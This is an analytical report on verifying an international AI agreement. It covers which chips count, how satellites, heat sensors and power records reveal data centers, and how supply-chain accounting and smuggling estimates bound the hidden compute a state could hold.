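Gaming cards can run AI models, and Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft therefore counts any hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's computing capacity, so around 48 of them in one place would reach the limit. No gamer is likely to own that many, but a small business that renders films might.

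MIRI's explanation of the memory test refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a type found in AI chips but not in ordinary gaming cards. But the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which seems to include gaming cards' memory too. Even if that memory counts, a cluster of RTX 4090s would reach the computing limit first, because it would take 54 cards, at 24 gigabytes each, to exceed the memory limit.

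Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis and call for further research on whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, however, concludes that not even the Chinese government could secretly assemble a project using 5 to 10% of all the computers in the world. Plan A would restrict or redesign consumer chips only if production seemed likely to roughly double.

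That argument works for a project large enough to rival the world's data centers. Matching the optimistic project's 3,200 H100e would take only about 9,600 RTX 4090s, a tiny part of the world's supply. These cards would be a poor substitute for AI chips because each has little memory, so large models would have to be spread over dozens of them. But an agreement that exempted them completely would let a state try to build such a cluster without declaring it.

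### Chips built only for inference

Some chips are designed to run models and are of little use for training them. A limit on training runs would never apply to these chips, yet they may be what a project with many research agents needs. MIRI's definition of AI chips explicitly includes them.

Cluster sizes are hard to measure in H100e because the unit leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, has only 15% of an H100's computing capacity but has more and faster memory. MIRI's original definition allowed up to 107 H20s in an undeclared cluster, with about 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total. The amended definition allows 13. The lower limit may be the amendment's most useful effect on covert research, although MIRI presents it as a measure against training, which H20s can also do.

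When a state declares an inference cluster, the verifier learns where it is but not what its agents are working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. They considered this manageable in August 2025 because models then did not seem able to advance AI research substantially. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work.

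One suggested safeguard for declared sites is to connect the chips with slow cables, so that they can run models but not train large ones. Research agents could still work almost as before, because each server, or each rack for the largest models, can run its own agents and send their results as text.

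## What satellites, heat sensors and electricity records can reveal

Power use and heat can help a verifier find clusters that a state has left off the register. AI chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so every cluster needs equipment to supply power and remove heat, and at a large site most of that equipment is outdoors. A verifier can photograph the equipment from orbit, measure its temperature, or look for the cluster's electricity use in a utility's records.

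### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's catalogue is probably the best-documented public attempt to locate AI data centers and estimate their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find a site, identify the cooling equipment, estimate the power from the cooling, and then estimate the compute from the power.

They find most sites by getting rough locations from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then searching satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by luck, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

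An AI data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory, but three features together usually distinguish it. Cooling units, which look like rectangles with fans on top when seen from above, stand around the building or on its roof. A row of backup generators stands beside the building, and a substation is nearby. In China, the substation is often inside a building, with only its cables visible.

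Cooling equipment is the most useful of these for estimating power, because its capacity has to match the heat. With images of 30 centimeters per pixel or better, analysts can count the fans. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its fans and its floor area. A simple formula gives the power of the computing equipment:

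power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To get the whole site's power, the analysts normally multiply the result by 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implies. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those figures. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in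 Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The last step requires knowing which chips are inside, and photographs of a finished building don't show that. Analysts usually infer the chip type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. They then divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the servers and network.

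On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported a figure of 15% in November 2025. Working mostly from public sources, Epoch AI thus tripled its coverage in a year while the world's stock of AI compute was growing fast. About half of all AI compute is still missing from the catalogue, though presumably few of its owners are trying to hide it. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites, most of them in the United States, and warns that data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

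Finding a data center from images alone is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has used satellite images to study nuclear facilities. Its recent study, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding a data center from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so a single pass over China would cost at least $140 million at list prices. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay that, but it would still have to distinguish data centers from other buildings.

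### Horinger, building by building

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), applies the method in a country where less is on the public record. The campus had three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone had few cooling towers or none. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry-average power for the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone probably held ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

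The analysts then had to work out which of the four buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. Others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a fan is spinning because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's timeline of the site also mentions cars parked outside one building. By August 2026, three buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, the analysts relied on a local government notice from September that it was complete, and added three months for installing servers.

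The cooling equipment indicated a capacity of 286 megawatts across all four buildings. A published figure put the area's racks at about 76% full, which reduced the estimate to 216 megawatts for all four buildings and 170 for the three in use. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales, and assumed four months between sale and installation, to estimate that the three buildings contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

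That interval is wide enough to hide a cluster of 50,000 H100e. Satellite images could therefore show that a site like Horinger exists, but not whether its owner had declared all the chips in it. Inspectors would have to check that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design. For AI, inspectors would check that a declared data center has no hidden rooms where undeclared chips could run.

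Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger. The project had an official opening ceremony, Huawei documents described its servers, and officials reported its progress. Without this public information, an analyst who found a site with 170 megawatts of computing equipment would have to guess who made the chips, and therefore how much compute the site held.

A verifier would at least have had plenty of warning. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, in June 2025. A second building followed in May 2026 and a third by August. That warning is very useful if the parties need time to respond before a covert project matters, but someone has to notice the construction and understand what it is for.

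FAS likewise found that satellite images are better for tracking a data center's construction than its operation. In April 2025 the builder of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Once a site is finished, little changes between images. Old images are easier to buy than new ones, so an analyst who becomes suspicious of a finished building can go back and follow its construction. Images from before the roof went on may show how the builders planned to arrange the racks.

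### Smaller clusters look more ordinary

Horinger and Ajman are large. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs change as a cluster shrinks from 10,000 H100e to 100. They assumed that each H100e draws about one kilowatt and that no one tries to hide the cluster.

| Cluster | Cooling equipment outdoors | How common such equipment is in the United States | Steady load | Data centers worldwide with at least that load |
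|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers of any size: 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones | 10 MW | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or a pad | Central chillers: 3% of commercial buildings, with 19% of the floor space | 1 MW | Somewhere between the other two rows |
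| 100 H100e | A few condensers beside a 12-meter container | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of commercial buildings | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |

A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, and the kind of cooling towers it needs make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard a row of them next to such a small building as an anomaly. The 3% figure supports this less than it seems to, because 3% of the nearly six million commercial buildings in the United States is well over 100,000. A better clue is the amount of heat relative to the building's size. Ten megawatts from 2,000 square meters is 5 kilowatts per square meter, dozens of times what an office gives off. This clue is much weaker if the cluster is in a corner of a very large building, where big cooling towers are normal.

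A cluster of 1,000 H100e needs the same sort of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. From the outside, a container holding 100 H100e looks like any other building with air conditioning. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but those pictures also show only the outside. A state can also refuse to let them into its airspace.

The main empirical check on this comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to identify which buildings are data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

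This is thin evidence for a limit at 10 megawatts. The test set contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites, and a perfect score on ten sites would be much weaker evidence than one on a thousand. They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100e rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

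The amount of compute that a limit in megawatts allows also depends on the hardware. At the rates given earlier for whole sites, 10 megawatts supports about 3,700 H100e of Huawei's hardware, 7,100 actual H100s or 9,100 H100e of hardware like that in Colossus 2. When chips become twice as efficient again, 10 megawatts will support about 18,000 H100e. The optimistic project from the earlier estimate needs about 3.5 megawatts, slightly more than the largest data center that Clymer's program missed. The pessimistic one needs about 300 megawatts, 30 times the limit.

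### What heat shows

An ordinary photograph shows that a building has cooling units, and a thermal image can also show whether they are working, because thermal sensors record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off.

Until recently, thermal images from civilian satellites were too coarse to show details of a single building. Landsat 8, an American government satellite, has a thermal resolution of 100 meters, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill a fifth of one pixel. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, the same building would cover about 160 pixels, enough to separate a hot row of chillers from a cool roof.

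SatVu (2025) had already published a thermal image at that resolution of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that the image showed heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. Unlike ordinary cameras, thermal sensors also work at night, but clouds block both. Radar satellites can image the ground through clouds, but they record shape, not temperature, so they are more useful for monitoring construction.

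A lack of heat can also show that a data center isn't running. The analytics company SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt data center building that was reportedly due to start up in October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that all the rooftop cooling units were installed but cold, so the building wasn't yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and has a reason to show it working, but the inference is simple.

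Heat reveals much less about what a building is for. The Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, and an AI cluster drawing the same power would give off as much heat. A thermal image could confirm that a suspicious building uses far more energy than its supposed business would need, but it couldn't distinguish AI research from other computing, or even from some kinds of industry.

It is unclear how small a cluster HotSat-2 could identify. FAS lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for future research. For a cluster of 1,000 H100e, the sensor would presumably detect only a few warm chillers, much like those on a hospital.

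### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night. A data center's load is high and almost flat around the clock, so a verifier with access to a utility's billing records could look for customers with that pattern.

Many of them would not be data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten name cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores, and factories that run continuously, such as smelters, chip plants and paper mills. The US government's energy statistics agency has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or about 75 megawatts each. The worldwide counts of data centers in the table above come from a 2023 estimate, and the count for sites above 10 megawatts is a 70% interval. The estimate is probably too low because its sources miss many Chinese sites and many that companies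 run for themselves.

A verifier could check every suspect site in a country if the threshold were 10 megawatts, but there would be too many to check at 0.1 megawatts. The United States has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of at least 0.1 megawatts, as well as millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, and a cluster of 100 H100e would not stand out among those customers.

The verifier needs records for individual customers, because a hidden cluster would use too little electricity to stand out in national totals. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of more than a million megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100e drawing 14 megawatts would be about 0.001% of that. Even Plan A's covert project with 500,000 H100e would need only around 0.1%.

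Individual electricity records belong to the utility, and a suspected country's government may own the utility or be able to tell it what to report. Satellite images don't depend on the cooperation of either.

A verifier with a meter at the site could learn more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for distinguishing training from inference by tracking the regular rhythm a training run creates in a site's power draw. Its tests use simulated data, not measurements from real data centers. The method could help check a declared site, but it may be less useful for detecting automated research, which could consist mostly of agents and small experiments with no single strong rhythm.

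A covert project could avoid the utility by generating its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw roughly 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. It therefore treats large-scale secret generation as a real possibility. But few states can build such reactors, and those that can would have to divert one from a navy that other countries watch closely.

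Gas turbines are much easier to get, but they are visible and pollute. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

Satellites can sometimes detect their exhaust too. Colossus 2 gets its power from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour, detected the plant's nitrogen oxides. Colossus 2 needs nearly a gigawatt for its computing alone. Turbines for a cluster of 10,000 H100e would burn roughly a seventieth as much gas, and this result doesn't show that TEMPO, whose pixels each cover 2 by 4.5 kilometers,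 could detect such a small source.

### Sites meant to be hidden

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its facilities, a verifier can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. This doesn't imply that a state trying to hide such a facility would probably succeed. They think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, and they describe the whole question as under-investigated.

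That range includes the pessimistic project if it spreads its work over five years, which would take about 42,000 H100e. Plan A's covert project is well above the range. Its 500,000 H100e would need 550 to 1,350 megawatts, and putting them all on a single site would create one of the largest data centers in the world.

Some data centers lack the usual signs even though nobody designed them to deceive. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI can't yet apply its cooling model to these buildings. It expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, which would help verifiers.

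Hiding one sign of a cluster tends to leave another. A cluster that looks like a factory from above still uses far more electricity than the factory's output would require. If it generates its own power, it needs fuel and gives off exhaust and extra heat. If it is underground, someone has to dig out and remove the rock, and get the heat to the surface.

Underground sites also vibrate because their cooling compressors and fans run constantly. Seismic sensors can detect this even when the site is hidden from cameras, but they have to be close to it, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Vibration and excavation also have many other causes. Intercepting network traffic is less promising because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the cluster.

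Most of these signs are ambiguous on their own and have to be checked in person, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends ordinary and infrared images especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

### Data centers under the sea

Putting a covert data center underwater would seem to solve its most conspicuous problem, waste heat, because cold water carries the heat away without cooling towers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e this way. It assumes a load of 150 to 200 megawatts, in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed.

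Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft ran 864 servers drawing 240 kilowatts in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates pods of about 400 servers each off Hainan.

Heat sensors would probably miss such a cluster once it was running. Teague and colleagues calculate that 200 megawatts of heat released into a current faster than 0.17 meters per second would warm the surface by less than 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents usually exceed that speed. In a calm lake, the surface would warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so sheltered water would be the worst place to hide a cluster. HotSat-2's sharper images don't help much, because its sensor lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

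Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might detect the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from its coast, so other countries would have to place their microphones in those waters, either secretly or with permission under the agreement. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a verifier that detected a hum would need to check its source, for instance with a small robotic submarine that maps the seabed by sonar.

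Construction and maintenance would be much easier to detect. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill in making pressure-resistant hulls, and they build them in a few large, well-known shipyards. About 60 ships can lay cables at sea, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle heavy power cables. Merchant ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has turned its transponder off. Tracking ships helps only if someone is watching at the time. A cable laid before the agreement began, or among other commercial work, might not stand out.

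Maintenance would give the verifier more chances to detect the pods. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would have one about every half hour. Many of these faults need a person to unplug or clean a part, which in current designs requires lifting the pod out of the water.

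Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Deliveries and staff attract little attention there, but other countries might find such a site more easily once it was running.

The argument about maintenance applies mainly to large training runs, in which thousands of chips must work together and one failure can stop them all. If a server running research agents fails, the others can carry on without it. Failures may also be rare, since less than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's cylinder failed in two years. A cluster of 10,000 H100e for running agents would fit into about ten pods and might need few visits. If so, the verifier would depend on noticing the shipyard's work and the laying of the power cable.

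## Accounting for chips through the supply chain

A cluster too small or too ordinary to notice from orbit still consists of chips that someone made, sold and shipped. A verifier can therefore look for hidden hardware on paper, by adding up every AI chip ever made and subtracting the ones it can account for:

chips that could be hidden = chips made − chips located − chips retired

The result is an upper limit because it includes chips forgotten in warehouses and chips whose owners never reported them. It also does not show where the missing chips are.

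Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that better ways of training across many sites will let small data centers work together as one, that hidden data centers may be hard to find, and that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would limit. The supply chain for chips is also narrow enough to watch. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centers too, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

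Satellite searches may fail for clusters below about 10 megawatts, but a register of individual chips works the same way for a cluster of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten note, however, that the chips for a small cluster are easier to steal in transit because fewer are needed.

### Where a verifier can count

A handful of companies control the main steps in making an advanced AI chip.

| Step | Who does it | What a verifier could count |
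|---|---|---|
| Building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Machines, by serial number and location |
| Fabrication, which turns discs of silicon called wafers into processors | TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors | Wafers, and working processors per wafer |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks delivered to each customer |
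| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |

A verifier can check these counts against one another, so falsifying one company's records wouldn't be enough to hide extra chips. Each H100 carries five memory stacks. Anyone who secretly made processors for 100,000 extra H100s would therefore also need 500,000 stacks and the packaging capacity to join them to the processors.

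Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. As a last resort, they could stop all AI chip production, which is feasible because there are few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough with today's supply chain, but they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

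If the system worked perfectly, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But that search would be big, because companies had already sold about 20 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025 and no international register of those chips exists.

### The balance at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten do the calculation with Epoch AI's ownership estimates. They give the figures in chips, but the figures are almost certainly in H100e, because their total matches Epoch AI's total in that unit.

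| | H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold by chip companies | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to owners in China | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 million |

About 4.5 million H100e have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of these, and they use that figure as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. The figure is their judgment rather than the result of a calculation, and it is twice the size of the covert project in Plan A.

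Even the 4.5 million isn't a true upper limit, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the estimates, covers who owns chips but not where they are. A chip that belongs to a well-known company could be in any country, or in an undeclared building. The figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips, so these must appear under other owners.

Delays between sale and installation also make chips harder to account for. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The chips may take months more to reach a data center and begin operating. If quarterly sales double every nine months, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of everything ever sold, or roughly 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. That would explain the whole gap between the 20 million H100e sold and the 16 million in operation. Even if no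 chips are diverted, therefore, several times the hardware of Plan A's covert project is in transit or being assembled into servers at any moment, and a verifier has to be able to tell these chips from diverted ones.

The total is an estimate, based mainly on company earnings and analysts' reports. A 10% error would be 2 million H100e, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten think is actually missing. A verifier with access to the factories' own records could estimate the total much more accurately, at least for recent chips.

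The table leaves out retired chips, which offer an obvious way to cheat. If a state owns 10 million H100e and reports that 3% of them failed in a year, when only 2% did, it can hide 100,000 H100e of working chips. The verifier could prevent this by insisting on seeing the failed chips before removing them from the inventory.

### What a 1% error amounts to

Counts of this kind go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at just over 15 million H100e when the sales data launched. The table below shows how large a 1% error becomes as the stock grows. The last two rows come from the Plan A scenario and assume extremely fast growth. The 2034 figure is as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

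| Date | World stock | 1% of the stock | Largest error that still rules out 500,000 hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20.2 million H100e | 202,000 H100e | 2.5% |
| End of 2026, extrapolated | 50 million | 500,000 | 1% |
| Start of 2029 | 200 million | 2 million | 0.25% |
| 2034 | 60 billion | 600 million | 0.0008% |

The problem in the last row becomes less important over time, because an error in the first count doesn't grow with production. If a verifier missed 2 million H100e in 2029 but tracked every chip made afterward, the hidden stock in 2034 would be at most 2 million, or 0.003% of the world's compute, and many of those chips would have worn out. By contrast, a 1% leak from new production would grow as fast as production did.

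Under a managed slowdown in which companies keep building data centers, tracking new chips matters more than finding every old one. Under a halt that stops chip production, the accounts depend almost entirely on the first count of existing chips. Counting early helps in both cases, because a 1% error would leave 500,000 H100e missing at the end of 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2029.

### What smuggling shows about today's records

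The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the scale of smuggling suggests that sellers and governments do not keep track of chips very well. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

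Epoch AI reached this number by two routes. One starts with the chips, about 282,000 H100e, that were allegedly diverted or went missing outside China, according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. That rate is a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80%. This route gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

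The other method starts with sellers inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and vendors advertise. Reporters counted 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Multiplying the number of sellers by their likely sales, and adding an allowance for smuggled chips that never reach this market, gives an estimate of about 700,000 chips.

Other researchers have made similar estimates. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

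Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the publicly alleged volume. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100e. Without these two cases, the public record would contain only about 30,000 H100e. A verifier that relied on investigations could easily detect very little smuggling or a great deal, depending on whether it caught one large smuggler.

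The other case resembles a chip balance for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown publicly where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

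In *Covert Compute*, written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, Kondi (2026) searched public documents for evidence of chip smuggling. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without the usual credentials sold them as part of much larger contracts. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The report also traces a network of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China.

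At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments together come to roughly 500 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. This percentage isn't a detection rate, because Kondi counted only chips named in the documents, and the purchasing records cover only about six months. Still, it suggests that a verifier would learn little from customs and procurement records unless it could also follow up on them.

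Checks after a sale are patchy. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. A single inspection can't establish whether the servers will be there the following month, and Kondi recommends treating these checks as a continuing duty.

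An agreement would allow better tracking than export controls do, with inspectors, a register and some help from the buyer's government. But a state's covert project might be harder to spot than ordinary smugglers. Reporters found gray-market sellers because they have to advertise for customers, which a state buying for itself doesn't need to do.

### How much could stay hidden under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's estimates for Plan A seem to conflict, mainly because they measure different things.

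In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year the accounts cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, which Hamamoto gives as about 2,800 H100e. That implies a world stock of about 280 million H100e. Governments fail to trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had taken chips out of service. Half of these chips later turn up in data centers that analysts find in satellite images. To find the last 0.5%, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

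The group's median of 1.5 million H100e, about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, is instead an estimate of how much a determined Chinese effort could divert if it started a year before the deal. Under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes a supplement to the scenario that gives an 80% interval of 0.1 to 1.4%, assuming that the United States carries out the plan competently and gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, says that a US project could probably divert a similar share, but that the group has studied this less closely.

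The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, gives a third version in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he reports that the group expects to locate all but 1.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that this number isn't in the scenario's main text. It is close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's interval and may come from there.

| Share of world compute | What it measures | In H100e |
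|---|---|---|
| 1% | Sales that governments can't trace in the first year | 2.8 million |
| 0.5% | What remains after the satellite searches | 1.4 million |
| 0.5% (0.1–1.4%) | What a competent Chinese project could divert | 1.5 million (0.3–4 million) |
| 1.5% | Chips not located, in Alexander's account | 4.2 million |
| 0.25% | The covert project in the scenario's Chinese branch | 500,000 |

One of the 0.5% figures covers everything that governments still can't find, including smugglers' stock and scrap, while the other covers what a single state could take if it tried. The 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for the chance that someone detects the project, so it measures what the project could acquire, not what it could keep using for ten years.

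Smugglers have probably taken about 3% of the world's chips under today's controls, six times the supplement's median. Part of the difference is reasonable, because an agreement would give verifiers better records and because much of the smuggled hardware seems to have gone to ordinary companies that might well declare it.

Growth explains more of it, because the 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 will be only 0.24% of the total by the time the world has 280 million. But a state that left those chips off the register would already have almost half of the supplement's median without diverting any more, though the chips would be several years old. The optimistic end of the interval, 0.1%, is about 280,000 H100e, slightly less than Epoch AI's lowest estimate of what smugglers had already brought in. The hidden share could be that low only if China declared most of its smuggled chips or inspectors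 found them.

### Chips made out of the verifier's sight

China has its own chip industry, but the table of production steps lists only companies outside China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants. The committee advocates tighter controls, so its assessment isn't neutral, but Huawei's chips do need far more power than Nvidia's for the same computing capacity. They are still good enough to fill the data center at Horinger.

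China can make these chips without EUV machines, but according to IFP it depends on an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, and on high-bandwidth memory. IFP wants to ban all exports of DUV machines and tighten the controls on memory to stop China's chip industry from growing. A verifier could use the same two dependencies to count chips. But chips made in China don't appear in foreign sellers' records, so outsiders have fewer records to count from as China replaces imports with its own chips.

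A declared factory that keeps false accounts may be the most realistic danger. Suppose a factory reports that 40% of the processors on its wafers work, when 50% do. For every 200,000 chips it declares, it could hide another 50,000. If these were as powerful as the average chip in Horinger, they would amount to about 36,000 H100e, or 11 times what the optimistic project needs. An inspector who counted only wafers would miss them, but one who also counted memory stacks might catch them, unless the state had stockpiled memory or learned to make its own.

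Foreign factories can lose track of chips as well. The House Select Committee describes shell companies that got around foundries' checks on their customers. A foundry deceived this way may count its chips accurately but record a false name for the buyer.

Building a chip factory in secret would be much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could do it today for frontier AI chips, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide. Hiding one will become easier if dangerous research needs fewer or simpler chips. But a factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied, so a verifier would probably lose the ability to find hidden clusters before losing the ability to find hidden factories. Tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips would give more protection.

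### Location checks built into chips

Inspectors can keep a register accurate with fairly simple methods. They visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think states could start this immediately, but inspectors would need access to every site.

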